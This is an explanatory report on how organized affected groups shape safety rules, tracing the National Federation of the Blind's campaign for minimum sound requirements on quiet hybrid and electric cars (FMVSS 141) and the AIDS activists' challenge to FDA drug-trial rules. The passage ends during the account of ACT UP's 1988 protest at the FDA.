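# How organized affected groups have shaped safety requirements for emerging technologies

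## How safety requirements are set and who can change them

A safety requirement is a rule that a product must meet to be sold or used. Legislatures, government agencies and private standards committees write these rules, often with an average user in mind, but the risk of a new technology seldom falls evenly. An affected group is made up of people who bear more of that risk than others, such as blind pedestrians near an almost silent car. An organized group has a body that acts for it over time.

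Organized affected groups have tried to change many kinds of requirement. Blind people have campaigned for a minimum sound level in quiet cars, AIDS patients for a different standard of proof in drug trials, parents for rear-view cameras, and disabled people for technical specifications that websites must meet. More recently, such groups have turned to rules for AI. Each campaign raises three separate questions: whether officials heard the group, whether the requirement changed, and whether harm fell. Officials may hear a group without changing the requirement, and even a changed requirement may not reduce harm.

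### The parts of a requirement

A safety requirement names a hazard, prescribes a test procedure and sets a passing mark. It also needs some means of enforcement. The test procedure specifies who or what the product is tested on and under which conditions. A requirement is a performance standard if its passing mark fixes a measurable result and leaves the design to the maker.

A hypothetical motorized door for apartment buildings closes by itself and has a sensor to stop it when someone is in the way. The hazard is being hit by the door. In the safety test, adults walk through at an ordinary pace, and the door passes the test if it hits them no more than 1% of the time. The maker runs the test and certifies the result.

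Suppose that 5% of the people who use the door walk slowly or use a wheelchair, and that the door hits them on 10% of their passages. If everyone uses the door equally often, this group makes 5,000 of every 100,000 passages and is hit 500 times. The door can still meet the 1% mark with 1,000 hits in total, which leaves 500 hits over the other 95,000 passages, a rate of about 0.53%. The slow walkers and wheelchair users then take half of the hits, and their risk is 19 times everyone else's.

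Each part of the requirement affects who gets protection:

- The test procedure. With only brisk walkers in the test, the measured rate is 0.53%. Adding slow walkers and wheelchair users in their true proportion raises it to 1%, and the door still passes. The 10% comes to light only if the tester reports each group's result separately, a practice known as disaggregated testing.
- The passing mark. A stricter average does not necessarily help. If the mark falls to 0.6%, the maker can comply by cutting the majority's rate to about 0.1% and leaving the minority at 10%. A mark of 1% for every group would force a redesign.
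- The hazard. A rule about blows from the door does nothing for a toddler whose fingers catch in the hinge.
- Enforcement. If nobody checks the maker's certificate, the other three parts may exist only on paper.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits private standards committees in the United States, similarly distinguishes between effectiveness, which is how well a standard's text would reduce the risk if makers followed it, and conformance, which is whether they do follow it. The effect on safety depends on both.

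### Three places where rules are made

Congress can write a requirement into a statute, but more often it orders or allows an agency to supply the details. Federal regulations generally begin with an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* (2011). The two agencies that matter most in the older cases are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug.

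In a private standards committee, engineers and other representatives of companies, laboratories and users agree on a technical text. The text is not binding by itself, but it gains force when an agency copies it into a regulation, when large buyers require it or, in Europe, when the law presumes that a maker who follows a "harmonised standard" meets its requirements.

#### The steps of a US rulemaking

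In rulemaking, an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and issues a final version. Outsiders can start this process with a petition, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives any interested person the right to ask an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. According to *An Overview of the Rulemaking Process*, a chapter in a law book, petitions are not very common, but the agency must acknowledge and consider each one.

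*Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* (2009), a section of the U.S. Code, requires anyone petitioning for a vehicle standard to state facts that they claim make it necessary, and gives the Secretary of Transportation 120 days to grant or deny the petition. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows NHTSA to consider not only the danger but also its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning a lawsuit, so it can deny a petition even when the petitioner is right about the hazard. Granting a petition opens a proceeding but does not guarantee a rule.

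The agency next drafts a proposal. If the draft is "significant", the White House budget office reviews it before publication. The review generally ends within 90 days and can be extended once by 30 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law program (EELP). Three agencies (those for the environment, workplace safety and consumer finance) must convene a panel of small businesses before proposing a rule that would heavily affect such businesses, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024). The general procedure doesn't require a similar panel for the people who bear a product's risk.

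Publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, opens the comment period. No statute fixes its length for all rules, though a presidential order recommends at least 60 days, according to Harvard EELP. Comments put evidence and objections on the record. The agency has to answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule, and a judge may later read those answers. Comments are not counted as votes, so a group that submits measurements has an advantage over one that submits only signatures.

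After an agency issues a final rule, a dissatisfied party can ask it to reconsider. NHTSA requires these petitions within 45 days of the rule's publication. The last step is court review. Judges normally ask whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons, not whether they would have chosen the same passing mark. In 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers can use reconsideration and the courts as readily as the people a rule protects, and they often have more lawyers.

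#### Inside a standards committee

Private committees set requirements by a vote of their members. Under the rules of ANSI (2025), anyone with a "direct and material interest" may take part, state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal. The rules have historically allowed no interest category more than a third of the seats on committees that write safety standards. Committees must at least consider having categories for producers, users and general interest, and may add one for the "directly affected public".

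One of ANSI's example voting rules requires approval by two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On a committee of 15, producers may hold five seats. If all five vote no and the other ten vote yes, the text passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of the ten abstains, it fails with nine votes out of 14. A lone member who represents an affected group cannot block the text alone, but if she objects, the committee must try to resolve her objection and give her its reasons in writing.

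Consumer representatives also have to be able to afford to attend. The rules forbid "undue financial barriers", but according to ANSI's slides on consumer participation (2025), each standards body decides whether to fund consumers, and ANSI offers its own fund to help. The slides also list what consumers can contribute, including knowledge of how people actually use a product and predictably misuse it.

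### Why people at risk often stay unorganized

Using any of these openings takes time and money. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group will usually fail to contribute enough of either, even when every member would gain if it did. A safety requirement protects people whether or not they campaigned for it, and one person's contribution makes no visible difference to a large campaign, so the rational choice for each person is to free ride, leaving the work to others.

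To see why group size matters, suppose a rule is worth $100 million in total to those who benefit and a campaign for it costs $1 million. In Olson's terms, a member will pay for the campaign alone only if her fraction of the group's gain exceeds the ratio of the cost to that gain, which here is 1%. If ten firms share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million, or 10%, and any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. If a million pedestrians share it, each gains $100, or 0.0001%, so none of them would pay for it alone.

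Olson called a group like the ten firms "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay the full cost alone, but members notice who isn't contributing, so the group may or may not act. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and it stays inactive unless something compels its members or rewards them individually. Larger groups are less likely to act for three reasons: each member's share of the gain is smaller, a small subset is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost, and organizing costs more. Large associations often survive by offering members separate benefits. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help against malpractice suits, and Olson argued that its political power was a by-product of such benefits.

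Schlozman's *Louder Chorus — Same Accent* reports that businesses made up a majority of the lobbying organizations active in Washington in every year studied between 1991 and 2011, while organizations for the less privileged never exceeded 3%. These counts don't measure how often each group got the policies it wanted.

People at risk from a product face further difficulties in organizing that Olson's model leaves out. Many do not yet know they are at risk. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a teaching text on political analysis, cites future victims of gun violence, who cannot organize because they do not know who they are. Illness and poverty also leave people with less to contribute, even when they are willing.

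Yet some groups exist that, on a strict reading of Olson, should not. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, calls the theory "seriously incomplete" and points to American environmental organizations. Foundations helped fund some of them at the start. Members give small sums, and underpaid staff stay for years, because they believe in the cause. Political entrepreneurs such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader influenced Congress without organizing consumers. Nader publicly labeled congressional votes as for or against consumers, and legislators came to fear the label.

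Olson's own text also allows for more group action than its reputation suggests. A group is more likely to act if a few members have far more at stake than the rest, or if it already exists for some other purpose and so has already done the work of organizing. Both conditions seem likely to matter for affected groups. A bereaved parent has far more at stake than the average parent, and an association that already offers its members services or companionship can add lobbying with little extra money or effort.

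### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at the proposal instead of the group, asking whether its costs and benefits each fall on a narrow segment of society or spread across many people. Gustavsson (1980) sets out the resulting grid in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*. The table uses Wilson's names and adds examples for illustration.

| | Costs concentrated | Costs spread widely |
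|---|---|---|
| **Benefits concentrated** | Interest-group politics: a disabled minority asks for a feature that car makers must pay for | Client politics: a patient group asks for a costly drug that all taxpayers fund |
| **Benefits spread widely** | Entrepreneurial politics: the car industry must pay for crash protection for everyone | Majoritarian politics: all taxpayers fund a pension for all |

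The car industry's place in Wilson's scheme depends on the rule at issue. The industry bears concentrated costs under a new crash standard, but it would be the client if it sought a rule that kept out foreign competitors at every car buyer's expense. A group that bears concentrated costs cannot always block a rule. Wilson's example, as Gustavsson relates, was the car safety legislation of the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organized companies. Campaigns of this kind tend to need a villain and to resist compromise, and Wilson warned that their politics may shape the remedy as much as analysis of the problem does.

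Wilson's and Olson's theories classify a disabled minority differently. In Wilson's terms its benefit is concentrated, because it goes to a narrow segment of the population. But that segment may contain hundreds of thousands of people, none of whom can make a noticeable difference alone, so Olson would still call it a latent group. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* therefore replaces "concentrated" and "spread" with "organized" and "not organized", on the ground that politics partly decides who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Gustavsson objects instead that the grid's results depend on the starting point. Weakening an existing safety rule looks like a favor to industry if one starts from today's law, and like the lifting of a burden if one starts from no law at all.

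### Groups "of" and groups "for"

An organization that lobbies for affected people may not consist of them. *General comment No. 7* (2018), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, distinguishes organizations *of* disabled people from organizations *for* them. Disabled people lead, direct and govern the first kind and make up a clear majority of its members. The second kind provides services or advocates on their behalf, and may put its own purposes first. The committee wants governments to give priority to the views of organizations of disabled people.

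The test is harder to apply to relatives' organizations. The committee accepts them where children, or people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, want that support, but it expects relatives to help them speak rather than replace them. Outside disability, the test may not work at all, because people killed by a product cannot govern an organization and only their families can act for them.

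### What counts as influence

A rule can follow a campaign without resulting from it. Influence here means the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose an agency adopts a new test procedure a year after a patient group demands it. If the agency's staff had already scheduled the change for that date, the group had no influence on the requirement. If they had planned it for three years later, the group brought the protection forward by three years.

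Finding out who gained is not enough either. Melnick borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's example of Baptists and bootleggers, who both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers profit, but they did not start the policy and could not sustain it for long alone. Researchers cannot directly observe what would have happened without a group's campaign, so they have to infer it from an agency's earlier plans, from places without a campaign, or from statistical comparisons across many rules. This is hardest when a group has prevented a change, because an agency that quietly drops a plan to weaken a rule may leave no new rule to study.

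## Making a danger measurable: blind pedestrians and quiet cars

At low speed, many hybrid cars run only on their electric motor and, like fully electric cars, make very little sound. Blind people listen to traffic to cross streets, so a car they cannot hear is a hazard, and a white cane or guide dog offers little help against it. In 2003, members of the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), a US organization of blind people, began pressing for a remedy. In 2016, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 141 (FMVSS 141), a performance standard that sets the minimum sound a hybrid or electric car must make at low speed.

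When the NFB started, it had no injury figures and no unit of measurement for stating its demand. Getting both took much of those thirteen years.

### Listening tests without casualties

The fullest account of the early campaign is *Belling the Cat* (Stein, 2011), written by a participant and published in the NFB's own magazine. In November 2003, Stein, a blind writer, stood at the curb outside her house to hear a friend's new Toyota Prius start. She heard sparrows, a distant leaf blower and, a minute or two later, the car door opening again. In between, the friend had driven to the end of the block, backed past her and returned.

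NFB members had passed a resolution on quiet vehicles at their 2003 convention, but several board members were sure they would hear tires and wind. The president had a staff member drive a Prius past the headquarters in Baltimore, and those who went outside to listen heard neither at slow speeds. In early 2004 he appointed Stein to chair a committee on the problem.

The demand conflicted with the NFB's philosophy. For decades the organization had held that blind people should learn to live in the world as it was, not ask others to adapt it. But the committee could think of no training that would let blind people locate a silent car. Its members also realized that sighted pedestrians and cyclists listen for cars they can't see. In Wilson's terms, the proposal's benefits therefore extended beyond a narrow segment of society toward everyone who walks or cycles.

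Stein asked the head of a consumer group with a strong record on safety for advice. He asked how many people had died and told her, "You've got to have casualties before you can get anything done." This was a fair description of how agencies set priorities, but it left the NFB with a timing problem. Hybrids were still too rare for crash records to show much, and by the time the records showed more, quiet cars would have been on the road for years.

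In the meantime, the NFB held demonstrations. At its 2005 convention, about 25 blind people waited beside a hotel parking lot, ready to raise a hand when they heard a Prius go by. A staff member drove the car around the lot repeatedly while they were still asking one another when the test would start. Stein herself calls the test small and uncontrolled.

In November 2006 the NFB held a conference with 40 participants from 13 states, including acoustical engineers, pedestrian advocates and supporters of electric cars. The organizers had invited all the major carmakers, but none came. Three months later a Toyota spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had not been aware of the issue, although the NFB had tried repeatedly to reach the company.

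About 30 participants listened for two hybrids, a Prius and a Honda Civic. At an intersection, they generally heard the Civic at about 30 feet and did not hear the Prius at all. At an alley, they heard the Prius at about 15 feet. NHTSA later reclassified the Civic hybrid as a conventional car because its engine always runs while it moves, so the contrast between the two cars was more informative than the organizers may have known.

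Several participants suggested that blind people carry a device that beeps or vibrates when a hybrid approaches. Most of the blind participants objected that somebody would have to pay for it, many people would not carry it, and a beep could not convey a car's position, speed and direction as engine noise does. One of the engineers then pointed out that the law already set a maximum sound level for vehicles and asked why it should not also set a minimum. This gave the NFB a measurable requirement that a regulator could write down and carmakers could meet by any means they chose.

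### The engineers' committee and the laboratory

In April 2007 Stein and a colleague met members of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body that writes technical standards for vehicles. The engineers advised them to ask for "usable audible feedback" and never for "noise", which they had spent their careers removing. SAE formed a subcommittee that met monthly and later became a full committee. NHTSA joined the work that August, alongside carmakers' associations and representatives of blind people, according to NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016), the final rule that created FMVSS 141. The SAE group eventually produced a procedure for measuring a vehicle's minimum sound, but left NHTSA to choose the level required to pass.

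At an NHTSA public meeting in June 2008, participants watched a video about a laboratory study by Lawrence Rosenblum of the University of California, Riverside. His subjects listened to approaching cars through headsets. Stein reports that they recognized a hybrid in battery mode much later than a conventional car, with a difference of as much as 75%, and that some did not notice the hybrid until half a second after it had passed.

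NHTSA then ran its own version with 48 legally blind people who traveled independently. They listened to recordings of two hybrids and two conventional cars against quiet rural and moderately noisy suburban backgrounds. In the suburban noise, they detected conventional cars approaching at 6 mph an average of 5.5 seconds before arrival, and hybrids 3.3 seconds before. For cars backing out at 5 mph, the times were 3.5 seconds for conventional cars and 2.0 for hybrids. When the cars slowed as if to turn, listeners noticed the hybrids earlier, 2.3 seconds ahead compared with 1.1 for conventional cars, because the hybrids' energy-recovering brakes make a distinctive sound.

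In a later experiment, NHTSA's researchers blindfolded all the participants and found that, on average, blind people heard an approaching car as well as sighted people did. Blind pedestrians are therefore at greater risk because they cannot also see the car.

### Counting crashes

To measure injuries rather than laboratory delays, NHTSA turned to police crash records. It wanted to compare the number of pedestrians hit per mile driven but had no mileage figures for hybrids. Instead, it calculated what share of the cars involved in any kind of crash had hit a pedestrian.

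The first study, published in 2009, covered 12 states and mostly the years 2000 to 2006. It did not include California or New York, where hybrids were popular. Of 8,387 hybrids in crashes, 77 (0.92%) had hit a pedestrian, compared with 3,578 of 559,703 conventional cars (0.64%). NHTSA reported that the hybrids' rate was 40% higher overall and twice as high in certain low-speed maneuvers.

The second study, from 2011, added more years of data and raised the number of states to 16. *Progress on the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act* (Paré 2017), an article by the NFB official who led the later campaign, puts the excess for hybrids at 35% in crashes with pedestrians and 57% in crashes with cyclists, while the 2016 rule gives 19% and 38%. The figures appear to differ because NHTSA moved two Honda models, the Civic and the Accord, to the conventional group for the rule. A further update, covering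 68,950 hybrids in crashes, found that the odds of having hit a pedestrian were 21% higher for hybrids at all speeds and 52% higher in low-speed maneuvers. After adjusting for driver age, vehicle age, city size and other factors, the odds were still 18% higher.

The weak point is measuring pedestrian crashes as a share of all crashes. The Motorcycle Industry Council, which wanted motorcycles left out of the rule, argued that hybrid drivers may be more careful. Suppose that conventional cars have 1,000 crashes, 6 of them with pedestrians, and that hybrids driven just as far have only 700 crashes, also 6 with pedestrians. The pedestrian share is then 0.60% for conventional cars and 0.86% for hybrids, 43% higher, although both have the same number of pedestrian crashes. NHTSA's adjustment does not solve this problem, because it also uses only cars that have crashed.

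A better argument for NHTSA's reading is that the excess for pedestrians was greatest in low-speed maneuvers, where hybrids are quietest. General carefulness would not obviously produce that pattern. But the excess for cyclists was smaller at low speed (50%) than across all speeds (58%). The records also did not support a claim about deaths. In 2008 hybrids and electric cars killed 0.85 pedestrians per 100,000 registered vehicles, against 1.57 for conventional cars. NHTSA left deaths out of its estimate of the rule's benefits, partly because most happen at speeds where tires and wind make all cars audible.

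The state records also had no information on the pedestrians' eyesight. The NFB had been told to produce evidence of casualties, but the casualties NHTSA eventually counted were pedestrians in general, and nobody could tell whether any of them were blind.

### From state bills to a federal act

While NHTSA gathered data, NFB affiliates got bills introduced in Maryland, Virginia, New York, Hawaii and several other states. Some required quiet vehicles to make a warning sound, and others barred state agencies from buying such vehicles. No state enacted a sound requirement, but the bills showed carmakers that a model sold everywhere could be too quiet for one state and have its added sound rejected by another. According to Stein, the industry also feared that somebody would prescribe a sound so silly that the public would turn against all warning sounds. Once some kind of rule looked likely,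 a single federal rule was likely to cost carmakers less.

Early in 2008 the president of the NFB's New York affiliate called his representative, the Democrat Edolphus Towns, who had once taught him to travel as a blind person. Towns agreed to sponsor the first bill in Congress on quiet cars. The Republican Cliff Stearns hesitated until a hybrid nearly struck him and his wife in a supermarket parking lot. The bill gained 88 cosponsors that year but no hearing. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2009, and by the end of that year's session 171 House members had signed on.

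On May 18, 2010, the NFB, the American Council of the Blind (ACB) and two carmakers' associations agreed on a revised text. One concession was a longer schedule. The original bill gave NHTSA two years to study the problem and manufacturers two more to comply, and the law as passed allowed three years for each. In return, the blind groups gained the industry's support in Congress. Committees in both chambers had attached the text to a larger vehicle safety bill, which stalled when carmakers fought other parts of it. With the carmakers as allies, the NFB revived the separate quiet-car bill in the last weeks of the session. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the House approved it by 379 votes to 30 after nobody there spoke against it. President Obama signed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act on January 4, 2011.

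The Act ordered NHTSA to require an "alert sound" on hybrid and electric vehicles that would let pedestrians discern a vehicle's "presence, direction, location, and operation". It left the agency to set the sound level.

### How the law became a test

NHTSA began from distance. A pedestrian should be able to hear a car early enough for a surprised driver to react and stop. If *v* is the speed in meters per second, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the rate of braking, the distance needed is

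*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

To calculate stopping distance, NHTSA used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking on a dry road at 5.4 meters per second squared. At 10 km/h, the car travels 4.2 meters before the driver brakes and 0.7 meters afterward, about 5 meters in all. The stopping distance is 11 meters at 20 km/h and 19 meters at 30 km/h. In 2006, listeners noticed a Prius at 15 feet (4.6 meters), slightly less than the distance a car needs to stop from 10 km/h.

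NHTSA then calculated how loud a sound must be for a person at that distance to notice it, using a computer model of human hearing and assuming a moderate suburban background of 55 decibels. The model works on narrow ranges of pitch, called one-third octave bands, because street noise can drown out a sound at one pitch and leave another audible.

A test microphone stands only 2 meters from the car's path, so NHTSA had to add back the decibels that the sound loses on its way to the pedestrian: 5.8 at 10 km/h, 12.3 at 20 and 16.8 at 30. NHTSA's January 2013 proposal required 42 decibels in the lowest band for a stationary car. It set the levels for the three speeds at 48, 54 and 59 decibels, which are the sums of 42 and each loss, rounded.

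The 2013 proposal required a minimum sound level in eight frequency bands. Carmakers said this was more than safety required and asked for two. NHTSA then tested the hearing model on listeners and compared possible alert sounds with recordings of background noise from 17 places along one street in Newton, Massachusetts. It estimated that a pedestrian would hear an alert 55% of the time if it met the minimum in one band, 81% in two, 93% in three and 97% in four, and that further bands would add almost nothing. The final rule lets carmakers meet either minimums in four bands, or minimums in two bands plus a minimum for the two combined.

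Paré gives one figure for each speed range. The table lists these beside the distances NHTSA calculated, which apply at the lowest speed in each range.

| Speed | Distance at which a pedestrian should hear the car | Minimum sound level |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary to under 10 km/h | 2 m | 44 dB |
| 10 to under 20 km/h | 5 m | 51 dB |
| 20 to under 30 km/h | 11 m | 57 dB |
| 30 km/h (18.6 mph) | 19 m | 62 dB |

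The figure for reverse is 48 decibels. These numbers simplify the requirement. They appear to describe the two-band option, since only that option has a combined minimum. A carmaker that chooses four bands must meet a separate minimum in each.

Carmakers and blind groups also disagreed about the speed at which the alert may stop. Carmakers wanted 20 km/h, as in Japanese and European guidelines, while the blind groups supported NHTSA's figure of 30 km/h. Measurements supported both positions. NHTSA drove 11 conventional cars past a microphone with the engine on, then let them coast past with it off. At 20 km/h, the difference was too small for most people to notice in nine of the 11, which suggested that a car without an engine would be just as audible. But when NHTSA tested whether the coasting cars were loud enough for the hearing model to predict detection at a safe distance, only one of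 the 11 passed at 20 km/h, while at least ten passed at 30 km/h. The carmakers' method compared a quiet car with an ordinary one, while NHTSA's compared it with what a pedestrian needs to hear. The Act's criterion was also what pedestrians could hear, and NHTSA kept 30 km/h.

### What the blind groups won and lost

The hardest argument was over whether stationary cars should make a sound. The NFB and ACB wanted them to, because blind people use idling engines to tell that a car is waiting and may move, to judge how wide a street is and to keep a straight line while crossing. Carmakers answered that a stationary car doesn't hit anyone. Mercedes proposed a brief sound when the driver released the brake. Nissan raised a more serious objection, that the sound of a stationary car could hide that of a moving one. It analyzed 30 traffic scenarios and found that sound from stationary cars would make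 the dangerous car harder to hear in 20 and easier to hear in two.

NHTSA doubted that blind pedestrians would try to cross in the situations that Nissan described. Its staff had learned to travel with a white cane at the NFB's headquarters, and had found that they needed to hear idling cars at intersections. NHTSA settled the matter by relying on the wording of the Act, because crash records included too few collisions of hybrids starting from a stop. It reasoned that a sound that reveals a vehicle's "presence" and "operation" has to be there before the vehicle moves. Carmakers did gain an exception for cars in "Park" and for manual cars with the parking brake on.

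The Act also prohibited an off switch. The NFB had opposed one, arguing that a driver should not decide whether a blind person can hear the car. The rule required every car of the same model and year to use the same sound, but NHTSA later proposed in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 141* to let drivers choose among several.

The blind groups lost mostly where NHTSA lacked measurements. The Act exempted only trailers, and the 2013 proposal covered heavy trucks, buses and motorcycles, as the groups wanted. The final rule dropped all three. NHTSA had tested one electric truck under standard conditions, taken rougher readings from four buses and tested two electric motorcycles. The truck was loud enough to hear without an alert. One motorcycle was audible at 10 and 20 km/h, but the other was not audible at any speed tested. NHTSA said it would do more research before proposing a rule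 for such vehicles.

NHTSA also dropped its proposed requirement that the alert's pitch rise by 1% for each km/h increase in speed. An engine's pitch rises as a car accelerates, and blind people use the change to tell whether a car is speeding up or slowing down. But NHTSA feared that the pitch test would not give repeatable results and might depend on the tester's judgment, and the law requires vehicle standards to be objective. The final rule instead requires the alert to grow louder with speed. NHTSA conceded that loudness was not a direct replacement for pitch, and Paré wrote that only experience would show whether it was enough.

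The largest loss was time. The Act called for a final rule by January 2014, but NHTSA didn't issue it until December 2016. Advocates can sue an agency over a missed deadline, as they did over rear-view cameras. A notice in the Federal Register (2017) then moved the rule's effective date from February to September 2017 because the new administration had frozen pending regulations. *The Sound of Success* (Paré, 2017) counts four delays in all. The trade magazine Tire Review reports that a 2018 revision delayed full compliance by another year, to September 2020. A later NHTSA rule, also titled *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles*, dealt with a further request from carmakers for more time.

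Paré cites a government estimate that Americans were buying about 1,563 hybrid and electric cars a day. At that rate, they would have bought about 1.7 million in the nearly three years between the deadline and the rule. Some of those cars already had alerts, but the law doesn't require owners to retrofit the others. Some of the delay was reasonable, however. Paré admits that the Act had promised manufacturers three years to comply and that the rule gave them less.

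### Did harm fall?

NHTSA expected that quiet operation would cause 2,464 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists over the lifetime of model year 2020 cars, if hybrid and electric cars made up 4% of all registered vehicles. It estimated that the rule would prevent 2,390 of them. NHTSA assumed that the excess in the crash studies came from the lack of sound. It also counted no benefit for fully electric passenger cars, because it assumed that their makers would have installed speakers without a rule. If so, the requirement made a difference mainly for hybrids, although the campaign may have influenced what electric car makers did voluntarily.

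Great Britain has figures from before and after a similar rule, which has required new models of hybrid and electric cars to sound an alert at speeds below 12 mph since July 2019. In *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, Wadud (2025) divided the number of pedestrians hurt or killed by cars and taxis by the miles each type of car drove.

| Pedestrian casualties per billion miles | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 | Change |
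|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 137.2 | 57.8 | −58% |
| Hybrid cars | 201.6 | 120.1 | −40% |
| Combustion cars | 73.6 | 58.9 | −20% |

Combustion cars serve as a comparison because streets were becoming safer for pedestrians anyway. If the rate for electric cars had fallen by the same 20%, it would have ended at about 110, but the actual rate was 47% lower than that. The rate for hybrids was about 26% lower than the same calculation would predict. Wadud thinks the alerts probably contributed, but that the data are not enough for a firm conclusion.

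The yearly figures give more reason than the averages do to doubt that the alerts caused most of the fall. Electric cars were rare from 2014 to 2018 and accounted for only about 154 casualties, and their rate swung from 329 per billion miles in 2014 to 121 in 2016. It then dropped from 132 in 2018 to 84 in 2019, when the rule was in force for only half the year and only for new models, and to 57 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted traffic. After that it hardly moved, even though the number of electric cars nearly tripled in 2022 and 2023, from 292,000 to 806,000, and a growing share had alerts. If the alerts had caused most of the fall, the rate should have kept falling as they spread.

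The rate for hybrids did keep falling, from 127 in 2020 to 99 in 2023, which fits a gradual effect better. But hybrids are also hard to judge because many in Britain are taxis, which drive three to four times as far as private cars and mostly in cities. Wadud's mileage estimates probably understate how far they drive, and a change in the number of taxis could shift the rate even if the cars sounded the same.

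Electric cars are also newer on average than combustion cars, and newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking and other equipment that prevents collisions. Comparing collisions only at low speeds, where the alert sounds, could help separate the effect of the alert from that of this equipment. Wadud recommends such a study, but the published rates combine all speeds. The rates also come from Britain, where the rule lets the alert stop at about 20 km/h, the limit carmakers had sought in the United States. They therefore don't measure the effect of extending the alert to 30 km/h, which blind groups helped to defend.

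The question remains open for blind pedestrians themselves. Wadud's analysis accounts for the age and sex of the injured but not their eyesight, a gap it shares with NHTSA's crash studies. A total for all pedestrians could easily hide even a large change for blind people. If one casualty in 200 were blind, for example, halving blind people's risk would lower the total by only 0.25 percent. The NFB also set out to prevent more than injuries. Stein had feared that blind people would stop going out alone. NHTSA accepted independent travel as a dimension of safety in its own right but did not quantify it, and crash records do not include trips that people no longer dare to make.

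## Changing what counts as proof: AIDS activists and drug trials

Blind pedestrians had to produce measurements before NHTSA would act, while people with AIDS in the 1980s faced a demanding standard of proof that the FDA already had for new drugs. Many people with AIDS expected to die before any drug met that standard, so they set out to change it, including who could join a drug trial, what participants could take and what result would count as success.

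### How a drug reached the market

US companies have had to test a drug's safety before selling it since 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US began requiring them to show that the drug works too. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* describes how regulators came to fear approving a dangerous drug more than holding back a useful one.

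*Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) describes the three phases in which a company tested a new drug on people. Phase I looked for a safe dose in a small number of people and took six months to a year. Phase II tested whether the drug worked in several hundred patients and took up to two years. Phase III followed thousands of patients for another one to three years. About 29% of drugs dropped out after Phase I, another 39% at Phase II, and 3 to 5% at Phase III. With laboratory work and the FDA's review, the whole process could take eight to ten years, while people diagnosed with AIDS lived about three years on average.

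In the later phases, researchers usually assigned patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison group, which often received a placebo (a pill with no active ingredient). Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the drug. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which activists circulated at an international conference in 1989, objected to four common features of these trials.

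| Trial rule | Researchers' reason for it | Activists' objection |
|---|---|---|
| A placebo group | It shows how patients would have done without the drug | Dying people go without treatment |
| Strict entry rules | An effect is easier to see among similar patients | The rules shut out people who had tried other drugs or could not tolerate them |
| A ban on other medicines | Other medicines could produce the result | Participants miss treatment that could keep them alive |
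| Death or worsening illness as the endpoint | These are the outcomes that matter to patients | The trial needs people to die or get sicker before it can end |

Both supporters and opponents of placebo trials could cite the trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug. Researchers assigned 145 people to AZT and 137 to a placebo, according to *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987). They stopped the trial early, in September 1986, because the difference in survival was so large. One person on AZT had died, compared with 19 on the placebo, as NIAID's *Understanding AZT and AIDS* reports. Comparing AZT with a placebo had produced a clear answer within months from fewer than 300 people. But at the AZT group's death rate, only about one of the 137 people on the placebo would have died in that time.

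Activists also argued that the strict rules produced bad data. Jim Eigo of ACT UP said that three major trials had recently collapsed because too few people would join, and those who did join took black-market drugs to protect themselves. The FDA replied that a placebo trial was the fastest way to learn whether a drug worked against a disease with no known cure. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported both positions in 1988.

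### The protest at the FDA

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York in 1987. It had advantages that Olson's theory would predict in a group that acts. Its members' lives were at stake, and gay communities had political organizations, clinics and newspapers before the epidemic.

On October 11, 1988, ACT UP and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Washington public broadcaster WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) puts the crowd at more than 1,000, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts it at about 1,500. Protesters lay under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". Police arrested nearly 175 people.

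To prepare demonstrators for questions, the organizers gave them a handbook of more than 40 pages on drug law and the approval process. They wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster once companies had shown them to be safe and plausibly effective. They also wanted AIDS trials to compare new drugs with existing treatments or with each other instead of with placebos. ACT UP also demanded that trials admit a wider range of patients and that insurers pay for experimental treatment.

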